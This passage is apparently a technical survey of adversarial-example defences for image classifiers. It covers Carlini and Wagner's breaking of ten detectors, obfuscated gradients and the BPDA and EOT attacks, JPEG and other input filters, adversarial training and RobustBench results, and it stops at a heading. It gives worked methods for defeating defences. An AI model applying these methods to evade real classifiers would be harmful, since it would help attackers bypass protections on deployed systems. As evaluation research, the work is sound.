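$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

If all K networks give an image the target label t, the image will probably get the same label under dropout patterns that the attacker has never tried. The runs then give similar outputs, so U is small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

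Feinman and colleagues' own results had shown signs of this weakness. One of their attacks kept altering the image long after its label had changed, moving it well inside the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, only 4% of those images had higher uncertainty than their originals, so a stable answer could still be wrong, as with feature squeezing.

Dropout raised the distortion the attack needed on CIFAR-10 fivefold, to 1.1, because the perturbation had to fool networks the attacker had not seen, as a transferable perturbation must. Spread evenly over the image, 1.1 is about five steps per colour value, which Carlini and Wagner judged imperceptible. They still considered this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and thought randomness the most promising direction for further work. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) adopted both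 the density score and dropout uncertainty because of this comparison.

### The results and the advice on testing

The table compares the distortion that an adaptive attacker needed with and without each detector, where Carlini and Wagner give figures for both.

| Defence | Images | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
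| Detector on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density score | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| 3×3 blur | MNIST | 2.05 | No increase |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | About 0.22 | 1.1 |

Carlini and Wagner counted six of the ten detectors as much less effective than their designers believed, even against a static attack. Against an adaptive attack, they counted five that gave no extra robustness, three that gave slightly more, and two that helped only on simple images. The last category fits the density score but not dropout, which increased the distortion an attack needed more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. None of the ten forced an attacker to make visible changes to CIFAR-10 images. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues note in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) that the study aimed to break the detectors, not to compare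 their performance, so the table gives only a rough ranking.

Carlini and Wagner mainly advised testing a detector with the strongest known attacks, and then with an attack designed to fool the classifier and the detector together. They also recommended testing on more than one dataset, because defences tested only on MNIST had generally done badly on CIFAR-10. They asked researchers to publish their code. They also asked them to report the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, because accuracy alone can mislead. On an equal mix of normal and adversarial images, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms has the same 60% accuracy as one that catches every attack but rejects 80% of normal images.

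Carlini and colleagues add in their later guidance that some systems must classify ordinary noisy images, so a detector that rejects such images may be unusable. Feinman and colleagues had already allowed for this by counting noisy images as normal in their tests.

### Attackers who cannot see the detector

One objection to these results is that real attackers seldom know a detector's parameters. Metzen and colleagues point out that users often see a classifier's predictions, whereas a detector's output usually stays inside the system. Grosse and colleagues had tested attackers who worked from a copy of the protected network. In the worst case on MNIST, only 6.7% of the JSMA images were both undetected and misclassified.

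Carlini and Wagner repeated this kind of test with their stronger attack. They split the training images in half, trained one protected network on each half, and gave the attacker access only to the first network. When the networks used Grosse and colleagues' extra class as their defence, 98% of the adversarial examples also fooled the second network. The distortion was 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither network had a defence, so the detector accounted for hardly any of the extra distortion needed to fool a network the attacker couldn't see.

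The other detectors did little better. Adversarial examples made against one copy of Metzen and colleagues' detector evaded another copy 84% of the time. Increasing the distortion by 28% raised this to 98%. An attacker with 5% of the training images, none of which the defender had used, did as well against the density score as an attacker with full knowledge. On MNIST, adversarial examples made for one dropout network fooled a second one 90% of the time, and increasing the distortion from 3.68 to 4.23 raised this to 98%.

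Keeping the detector's parameters secret therefore gives little protection. But these attackers knew the type of detector and how the defender had trained it, and they had similar images to train on. Where the detector was a separate network, they also knew the classifier's parameters. The experiments do not show how well an attacker would do without that knowledge, although the static attacks, which use no information about the detector, defeated several of the ten on CIFAR-10.

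## Image transformations and the ICLR 2018 re-evaluation

A detector only has to reject a suspicious image, but many systems must label every image, so their filter has to remove the perturbation. Guo, Rana and colleagues tested five ways of doing this on ImageNet photographs in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), which they presented at ICLR 2018. Athalye and colleagues then re-tested nine methods from the same conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they gave attackers useless gradients without removing the adversarial examples. Six of the seven failed completely and the other failed partly.

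### Five ways to rebuild a picture

Guo and colleagues' transformations included reducing colour to 3 bits, using the rounding filter from feature squeezing. Another simple method was to take 30 random crops of each image, enlarge them to full size and average the classifier's predictions. Cropping and enlarging moves and stretches the perturbation, so it may no longer line up with what the classifier responds to.

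JPEG compression was a natural candidate for removing adversarial perturbations because it discards detail that people hardly notice, and these perturbations are detail of that kind. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and represents each block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds each weight to a multiple of a number fixed for its pattern, which is generally larger for finer patterns. At quality 75 out of 100, the setting Guo and colleagues used, these numbers range from about 5 to 60 in common software.

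Suppose an attacker changes every pixel in a grey block by 8 steps out of 255. If the change happens to be spread evenly over the 64 patterns, each weight moves by about 8. When the filter rounds to multiples of 60, a fine pattern's weight of 10 and its changed weight of 18 both become 0, which removes that part of the perturbation. But an attacker who knows about the compression can put the whole change into a single pattern, moving its weight by 50 or more, which is usually enough to change the rounded value.

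Total variance minimisation drops about half the pixels at random and fills the picture in again as smoothly as possible. If m is a mask with a 1 for each pixel that the filter keeps and a 0 for the others, the filter looks for the image z that solves:

$$\min_z \; \|m \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\, \text{TV}(z)$$

The first term keeps z close to the input x at the surviving pixels. TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the second term penalises speckle, including most small perturbations.

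For each 5×5 patch of the picture, image quilting finds similar patches in a database of one million taken from clean photographs and pastes one of them in. The result contains none of the pixels the attacker changed, although the attacker still influences which patches the filter picks.

Guo and colleagues first attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, which classified about 76% of clean images correctly, and then filtered the adversarial images. Cropping restored the correct label for 40% to 60% of them, and total variance minimisation and quilting did so for 30% to 40%. Retraining the network on filtered images helped a great deal. With quilting, the retrained network withstood 80% to 90% of attacks made against the original network. When Guo and colleagues attacked the retrained networks directly, the three best filters kept accuracy between 31% and 50%, depending on the attack. For perturbations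 with a norm 1% of the image's, the best defences kept it over 60%.

All these attacks were static, because the attacker never knew about the filter, but Guo and colleagues aimed to build defences that would also work against an informed attacker. They argued that a strong filter should be random and hard to differentiate, and that total variance minimisation and quilting have both properties. They expected median filtering to be weak because an attacker can compute gradients through it.

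### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. The usual cause is a step such as rounding, which has no useful derivative, but numerical errors can have the same effect.
- **Stochastic gradients** differ from run to run because the defence makes random choices. A gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next.
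- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence repeats a computation many times. The gradient shrinks to almost nothing, or grows out of control, on its way back through the steps.

### Getting a gradient through a rounding filter

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with shattered gradients. Let ℓ(v) be the classifier's error on an image v, and g the filter. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole system is:

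$$\nabla_x\, \ell(g(x)) = D_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_v\, \ell(v)\Big|_{v=g(x)}$$

D_g(x) is the matrix of the filter's derivatives, which describe how each output pixel responds to each input pixel. For a rounding filter, every entry is 0 except at the boundaries between levels, where the derivative does not exist. The product of this matrix and the classifier's gradient is therefore 0 away from those boundaries, however large the classifier's gradient is.

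A filter has to leave normal images recognisable, however, so g(x) ≈ x. The attacker can therefore pretend that the filter does nothing and replace D_g(x) with the identity matrix:

$$\nabla_x\, \ell(g(x)) \approx \nabla_v\, \ell(v)\Big|_{v=g(x)}$$

In practice, the attacker runs the real filter, computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered image, and uses it to adjust the unfiltered image.

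Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.34 and x₂ = 0.60, and a filter rounds each to the nearest of eight levels, 1/7 apart. The filtered values are v₁ = 0.286 and v₂ = 0.571. The correct class leads by 0.2 − 5v₁ + 3v₂, which is 0.49. Raising x₁ to 0.341 doesn't change the filtered values, so the true gradient is 0 and an ordinary attack stops. BPDA uses the classifier's gradient, (−5, 3), instead, so the attacker raises x₁ and lowers x₂ to reduce the lead. After one step of 0.01, the pixels are 0.35 and 0.59, and the filtered image is unchanged. After a second step, x₁ is 0.36, which rounds up to 0.429. The lead falls to −0.23 and the classifier gives the wrong label, although neither pixel has changed by more than 0.02.

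The approximation works because it matches the filter's behavior over larger changes in the input. Rounding gives a constant output between boundaries, but over the full range from 0 to 1 the output rises by as much as the input. Each step is less accurate than one based on a true gradient, so the attack usually needs more steps.

If the filter's output g(x) is not close to its input x, the attacker can approximate the filter with another smooth function. One of the nine methods, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced the abrupt jumps with slopes, but only when computing gradients. Using a substitute to compute the classifier's output as well was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against another defence, PixelDefend.

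### Averaging over random choices

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with stochastic gradients. If a filter t is drawn at random from a set T, the attacker tries to raise the average error over all the filters in the set. Because the random choice does not depend on the image, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from k random draws:

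$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\ell(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x\, \ell(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x\, \ell(t_i(x))$$

Suppose, for one pixel, the random part of the gradient is typically five times as large as the steady part and follows a bell curve. A single draw then has the wrong sign about 42% of the time. Averaging 100 draws makes the random part ten times smaller, so the sign is wrong only about 2% of the time. The attacker needs to know what kinds of random choice the filter makes, but not the specific choices it will make when it processes the attacker's image.

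Xie and colleagues had proposed a defence that randomly resizes each image and pads it with zeros at random positions. It resizes a 299-pixel-square image to between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads it to 331, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The strongest attack they tested used a small, fixed set of these combinations and reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images the classifier had originally classified correctly. They dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". EOT samples a new combination at each step instead, and it reduced accuracy to 0%. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

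The same method defeated stochastic activation pruning, which switches off random units inside the network. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with L∞ perturbations of up to 0.031. The defence's designers had tested it only with a single gradient step.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the filters of Guo and colleagues using expectation over transformation (EOT) against cropping and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) against colour-depth reduction and JPEG compression. They needed both methods against total variance minimisation and quilting. Every targeted attack succeeded, even when the perturbation's Euclidean norm was only 1% of the image's.

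### Filters that use a generative model

PixelDefend uses a network that estimates how probable an image is, based on its training images. It changes the input one pixel at a time to make the image more probable, while staying within the perturbation budget. Its designers considered an attack on the whole system impractical because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. BPDA avoids both problems by treating the filter as the identity function in the backward pass, and it reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%.

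Defense-GAN searches for the closest image that a generator G can produce. The generator turns a short list of random numbers, z, into a picture, and the classifier sees only G(z). Athalye and colleagues first assumed that this search always finds the closest image. An attacker can then search over z directly:

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

Here ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. Any solution is an image the generator can produce, so a perfect filter would leave it unchanged. The attack succeeded on every MNIST digit tested, with perturbations averaging about 2.1 in L2 length, compared with 1.45 for an unprotected classifier.

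The real filter's search is imperfect, however, and it changed these images enough to make the attack fail. BPDA succeeded against the real filter only 45% of the time, with L2 changes of up to about 4. The generator itself can produce adversarial digits, so the remaining 55% accuracy comes from errors in the filter's search. Those errors are not a deliberate defense, and a better attack might get around them.

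The table gives the accuracy that the designers reported under attack and what remained after the re-test.

| Defence | Images | Budget | Reported | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | ImageNet | L2, 1% of image length | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | L∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
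| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | L2 of about 4 | Over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | Claim upheld | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both train the classifier on adversarial examples and have no filter. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust. Adding thermometer encoding made it less robust, apparently because the classifier had been trained against a weak attack on the encoding and remained vulnerable to a stronger one.

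### A detector that missed confident mistakes

The ninth method measures local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how an image's neighbours are spread around it. If r_i(x) is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour, measured in one of the network's layers, the estimate from k neighbours is:

$$\text{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\log\frac{r_k(x)}{r_1(x)} + \dots + \log\frac{r_k(x)}{r_k(x)}}$$

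With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the result is about 1.4. With distances 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is about 19. The result is higher when the neighbours are almost equally far away, as most are in a space of many dimensions. Ma and colleagues found that adversarial images had higher values than normal ones and trained a classifier to tell them apart. They told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant the method as a defence, but they had also tried an attack that penalised high values, and the attack never succeeded.

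That attack failed because an image's nearest neighbours change as the image moves, so a gradient based on the current neighbours is misleading. Athalye and colleagues instead ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier would mislabel with high confidence. At an L∞ budget of 0.015, classifier accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of the adversarial images, compared with 98% of normal images. The high values were therefore characteristic of certain attacks rather than adversarial examples in general. Feature squeezing also failed against high-confidence adversarial examples made by an attacker who did not know about it.

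### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a researcher suspect obfuscated gradients:

1. A single gradient step works better than many small ones.
2. A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient descent does not.
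5. A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Several of the nine defenses had shown signs of obfuscated gradients in their designers' own tests. An adversarially trained model using thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy against a white-box attack, but only 67% against examples transferred from another model. An attack with no limit on perturbation size succeeded less than 5% of the time against Defense-GAN's strongest classifier.

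Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested a learned compression model called Hyperprior as a filter. They saw the fifth sign: with 400 steps of projected gradient descent, accuracy stayed near 79% whether the L∞ budget was 2/255 or 8/255. Replacing the filter's gradients with random numbers gave almost the same accuracy, so the real gradients had not helped the attack. BPDA with a network trained to imitate the filter reduced accuracy to 1% at 4/255.

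Gradients can also be unreliable in a system with no rounding or randomness. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed an ordinary denoising network before a classifier and trained it for at most one pass through the data. Projected gradient descent lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points, but a form of BPDA succeeded nearly every time. Black-box attacks partly exposed the problem, but no longer did so when Boytsov and colleagues chose at random among three such systems for each prediction. On CIFAR-10, one of these random combinations kept 90.8% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, but 18.2% against an adaptive attack, so a researcher who ran only AutoAttack would have missed the failure.

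### Should a secret filter count as protection?

Defenders can object that real attackers do not know which filter they face. After corresponding with the designers, Athalye and colleagues noted that quilting might do better against an attacker who lacked full details of the process. But they argue that a realistic test should at least give the attacker the model's design and training method and the ability to submit images. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time, since a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

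The best evidence that keeping a filter secret helps concerns attackers who see only the final label. They submit many slightly different images and use the labels to trace the boundary between two classes. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that an unknown step such as resizing or compression could raise the average L2 change such an attack needed on ImageNet from 3.7 to 28.5. Many of the submitted images differed only in ways that the filter erased, so their labels gave the attacker no information. Running the attacks longer or with better settings did not solve this. Sitawarin and colleagues also cite two studies in which a little random noise hindered every existing attack of this kind.

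But Sitawarin and colleagues often needed only a few hundred queries to identify a common secret filter, and could reuse that knowledge for every later image. For resizing, they ran the attack on the small image that the classifier receives, then calculated the smallest change to the original that would produce the altered small image. Attacks that accounted for the filter were as effective as attacks on a classifier without one. These results are for common filters, and an unusual one might take longer to identify.

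In a stronger version of the idea, the defender scrambles small blocks of every image with a secret key and trains the classifier on the scrambled images. According to *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022), an attacker learns nothing useful about the model as long as the key remains secret. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) reports that such a defence withstood attacks that used a guessed key, averaged gradients over 30 keys, or transferred from a substitute model trained with another key. This is closer to Kerckhoffs' principle, because the method is public and only the key is hidden, but replacing the key presumably means retraining the classifier.

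Relying on secret random choices is harder to justify, since the EOT attacks succeeded without knowing them. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that randomness can even help an attacker who keeps trying. A random system that labels an adversarial image correctly with probability p does so N times in a row with probability p^N, which is only about 36% when p is 0.95 and N is 20. A system with fixed choices gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker.

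Lucas and colleagues also fixed the random numbers in three defences and attacked both the random and fixed versions. Two defences were about as robust with fixed numbers as with random ones. The third, a purifier based on a diffusion model, fell from 88% to 67% accuracy, but alternating between just three fixed noise patterns restored it to 88%. Some variation therefore made this attack harder, although an attacker could learn three patterns.

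*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* finds that most random filters are not random enough to stop even ordinary projected gradient descent, and describes a trade-off between robustness and invariance. Retraining the classifier further weakens the protection that randomness provides. A classifier trained on randomly filtered images, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments, learns to give the same answer whichever random choice the filter makes. This restores clean accuracy but makes the random choices less disruptive to an attack.

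### Simple transformations in recent tests

JPEG can still work very well against an attacker who does not know it is being used. Räber and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 4/255, alongside CRDR, a learned compression network with an adjustable realism setting. At the high setting, CRDR fills in plausible texture where compression has removed the original. The first three columns come from clean images or ten-step gradient attacks on a ResNet-50. The last column comes from a 400-step attack on a sample of 5,000 images.

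| Filter | Clean images | Unaware attacker | Best adaptive attack, 10 steps | Adaptive attack, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 7.7% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 34.5% | 19.2% |

With JPEG, accuracy fell by less than five percentage points when the attacker was unaware of the filter, but almost to zero when the attacker knew about it. The realistic filter did better, and its higher clean accuracy explains only part of the difference. After 400 attack steps, it kept 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% at the low setting. Räber and colleagues suggest that the invented texture covers up the perturbation. But accuracy nearly halved between 10 and 400 steps, and the longer attack reduced it to 6.5% at a budget of 8/255. Adding the realistic filter to 11 already robust classifiers made all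 of them less accurate.

*Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* reports a similar contrast for the perturbed images it tested against colour reduction. JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate to 0% at every quality level tested, as did a strong enough blur. When the attackers included a smooth approximation of JPEG in their search for perturbations, the success rate returned to between 82.5% and 93%. Against blurring, it reached at least 97%.

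An attacker who doesn't know about the filtering can still succeed. In *Latent Danger Zone* (2025), a black-box attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 65.4% of the time after JPEG compression. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) found that compressing images after a single-step attack on CIFAR-100 raised accuracy from 23.4% to 45.9%, well below the 79.3% on clean images.

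Evans and colleagues also tested the opposite order, in which the attacker alters an image that the system has already compressed. Compression made the classifier slightly easier to fool because it moved images closer to the boundaries between classes. They emphasise a fall to 8.5% accuracy, but with the same limit on perturbation size, compression added only about one to four percentage points to the single-step attack's effect.

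## Adversarial training and the multi-resolution defence of 2024

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences in 2018, and only two performed as their designers had reported. Both trained the classifier on adversarial examples and left its input unchanged. Adversarial training has since become the standard comparison for filters, because a filter is hard to justify if an adversarially trained classifier does better without one.

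### Training on the worst version of each image

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a low average error on the training images. Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues gave it in 2017, looks for a low average error on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

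The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the perturbation δ, within the budget ε, that most increases the error L on the correct label y, and the defender solves the outer minimum.

In the earlier example of cats and dogs, an attacker can shift furriness by 0.3 and a faint texture by 2.5. If a classifier adds the two features with weights a and b, the correct class scores a + b on normal images, so ordinary training raises both weights. Under the worst attack the score is 0.7a − 1.5b, so relying on the texture lowers the score and adversarial training reduces b. But the texture is useful on normal images, so giving it up can lower accuracy on them.

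Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used typical settings for CIFAR-10. In its basic form, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images, 1,024 or 2,048 at a time.
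2. Add a random perturbation within the budget of 8/255 to each image.
3. Run ten steps of projected gradient descent from there, moving each pixel value by 2/255 at each step.
4. Compute the network's error on the altered images, using the original labels.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce that error, then discard the altered images. The network has now changed, so the next batch needs a fresh attack.

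Many recipes, including this one, use a variant called TRADES, which also counts the error on unaltered images and lets the defender choose how to weigh it against the error on altered ones.

The ten attack steps make each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The loss of clean accuracy is harder to measure, because few papers report how an ordinary network of the same design performs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 184 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. At the usual L∞ budgets, the adversarially trained networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. For about half of the networks, Bunzel used an ordinary network of a related design, because nobody had published a figure for the same design. Leaving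 those out reduces the CIFAR-100 gap to 14 points and barely changes the CIFAR-10 gap.

### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

In 2020 Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings, so that researchers could no longer make a defence look good by tuning an attack badly. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail on it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

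- **Auto-PGD** is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. It maximises the usual training error.
- **Targeted Auto-PGD** aims for particular wrong labels and uses a ratio of differences between logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the inflated logits of defensive distillation would not flatten it.
- **Targeted FAB** (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
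- **Square Attack** changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the classifier's scores, so it can succeed where gradients are useless.

The website RobustBench tests classifiers with AutoAttack and ranks them by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. Its organisers invite adaptive attacks on the listed models. The site generally leaves out defences that make random choices or run an optimisation loop for each image, because these can make some attacks fail. That rule would exclude many of the filters in the 2018 re-test, such as random cropping, total variance minimisation and Defense-GAN. The leaderboard therefore mostly records progress in adversarial training.

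The table gives the leading results in per cent. The budget is 8/255 for both CIFAR collections and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Images | Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.6 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.2 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
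| CIFAR-100 | The same network with MeanSparse | 75.1 | 44.8 | 42.3 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.8 | 62.1 | – |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 60.1 | – |

MeanSparse acts as a filter inside an already trained network, replacing feature values close to their average with the average itself. Like colour rounding, this removes small variations and leaves the attacker without a gradient wherever it acts. MeanSparse seemed to add about two points of robust accuracy on both CIFAR collections. When attackers used BPDA to get past the missing gradient, the gain disappeared, and both networks scored slightly lower than they had without MeanSparse.

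The ImageNet record needs the same caution because Bunzel gives only its AutoAttack figure. A correction of similar size would lower it to about 60%, level with the ConvNeXt-L that *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested.

Progress at the top of the leaderboard has been slow. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10. A month later, Bunzel found no models from after 2024 on the leaderboard.

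### Scale, and the images that people also get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing power would close the gap between 74% and 100%. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial CIFAR-10 data, made by image generators, and fitted a formula to the results. For artificial images as good as real ones, it takes this form:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

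N is the number of parameters in the network, and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays constant.

According to the formula, the previous record-holder was too large for its amount of training data. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained with the same amount of computation, scored about one point higher. Reaching the record of 73.7% then required a bigger network, 300 million artificial images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations.

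But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Even approaching that level would require about 10^30 operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. This is a long extrapolation from much smaller training runs, and it assumes that training methods do not improve.

They then looked for the cause of the remaining 10%. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, and three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of those images. Their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

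Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most human judges made the same mistake as the network, for instance because a horse had come to look like another animal. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

Three judges from the research team are a small and not very independent sample, so the match with the predicted ceiling could be partly luck. The invalid images are harder to dismiss. The test depends on the assumption that no change within the budget alters what a picture shows, which is sometimes false at 8/255 on a picture 32 pixels square. This seems to be a problem mainly for robust networks, because an ordinary network can be fooled by changes that people cannot see, whereas an attack on a robust one often has to add something visible.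 But most of the 2,629 errors were on valid images, so the network's failures still account for most of the gap.

### Perturbations the training did not include

A robust accuracy of 73.7% applies to one perturbation budget and one measure of distance. Training with an L∞ budget of 8/255 excludes perturbations that turn a pixel from black to white, although on CIFAR-10 changing one pixel this way has about the same L2 length as changing every colour value in the image by 8/255.

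Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, found that a less drastic departure is enough. They slightly transformed the perturbation produced by the fast gradient sign method, the weakest attack in common use, before adding it to the image. Classifiers that resisted both AutoAttack and the unmodified fast gradient sign method were vulnerable to this version. Amerehi and Healy conclude that such classifiers may do poorly outside the threat their designers assumed. This does not contradict the leaderboard, which does not cover other perturbations.

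### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of new defences given the recommended adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from the three leading machine-learning conferences to cover a range of ideas, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than a baseline model. When contacted, every group of designers accepted that the attacks worked, except one that did not reply.

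None of this required new techniques. The designers' own tests had often failed because they reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence and did not adapt it to the new one. One defence replaced the usual ReLU with a function that keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Even a tiny change to the image then alters which outputs are kept, so the gradient does not help an attacker. In such cases, Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying attacks that use only the model's outputs.

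A subtler fault is an attack that optimises the wrong objective. Suppose an attacker has to fool both a classifier and a detector, and maximises the sum of their errors. One image produces errors of 9 and 0, so the detector still catches it. Another produces 3 and 3, which is enough to fool both. The first image has the higher sum, so even a perfect search would choose it over the one that works. A designer who ran this attack would wrongly conclude that the defence was strong.

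Tramèr and colleagues often had more success against detectors with a different goal. They chose a normal image from another class and altered the original until one of the network's inner layers responded to both in nearly the same way. A detector that uses that layer then has little information to distinguish the altered image from the normal one.

Some of the advice from Tramèr and colleagues conflicts. An attacker should normally include every part of the defence in the attack, especially any filter in front of the classifier. But many complicated defences depend on only one or two parts, and attacking those alone can be simpler and stronger. Only someone who has studied the particular defence can tell which advice applies. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues hold that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

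They also found that many defences that their designers had combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. As with thermometer encoding in 2018, the training had used an attack too weak to find the remaining adversarial examples.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that combines a random input filter with a vote inside the network. It seemed to match adversarial training without its drawbacks. They reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 for perturbations of up to 8/255, the usual limit, with clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 90%.

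The filter makes several copies of the image at different resolutions. It shrinks the image x to a width of d_i pixels, adds random noise n₁, enlarges the result to the original size and adds more noise n₂:

$$x_i = \text{up}\big(\text{down}(x, d_i) + n_1\big) + n_2$$

The released code also shifts the copies and varies their contrast and colour at random. The network receives the whole stack of copies at once, so a perturbation would have to work at every resolution despite the random changes.

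For the vote, several inner layers each get their own small classifier, which produces a set of logits. A rule called CrossMax combines these sets. Suppose three layers give "cat" and "dog" logits of (6, 2), (5, 3) and (1, 20), because an attack has pushed the third layer to an extreme. Averaging gives 4 for cat and 8.3 for dog, so the attacked layer decides the result. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit, which leaves (0, −4), (0, −2) and (−19, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest remaining score, which changes nothing here because both are 0. Finally, it ranks each class's scores and takes the one at a fixed place in the ranking. The released code uses the third highest, but this example uses the second highest because it has only three layers. That gives 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so cat wins and the extreme value doesn't affect the result.

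The most persuasive evidence was visual. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a blank image and changed it, without any limit, to raise the network's score for "cat". The result had recognisable features of a cat, whereas the same search on an ordinary network produces something like static. This suggested that the network's gradients were sound and that it relied on the same features as people do.

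### The re-evaluation

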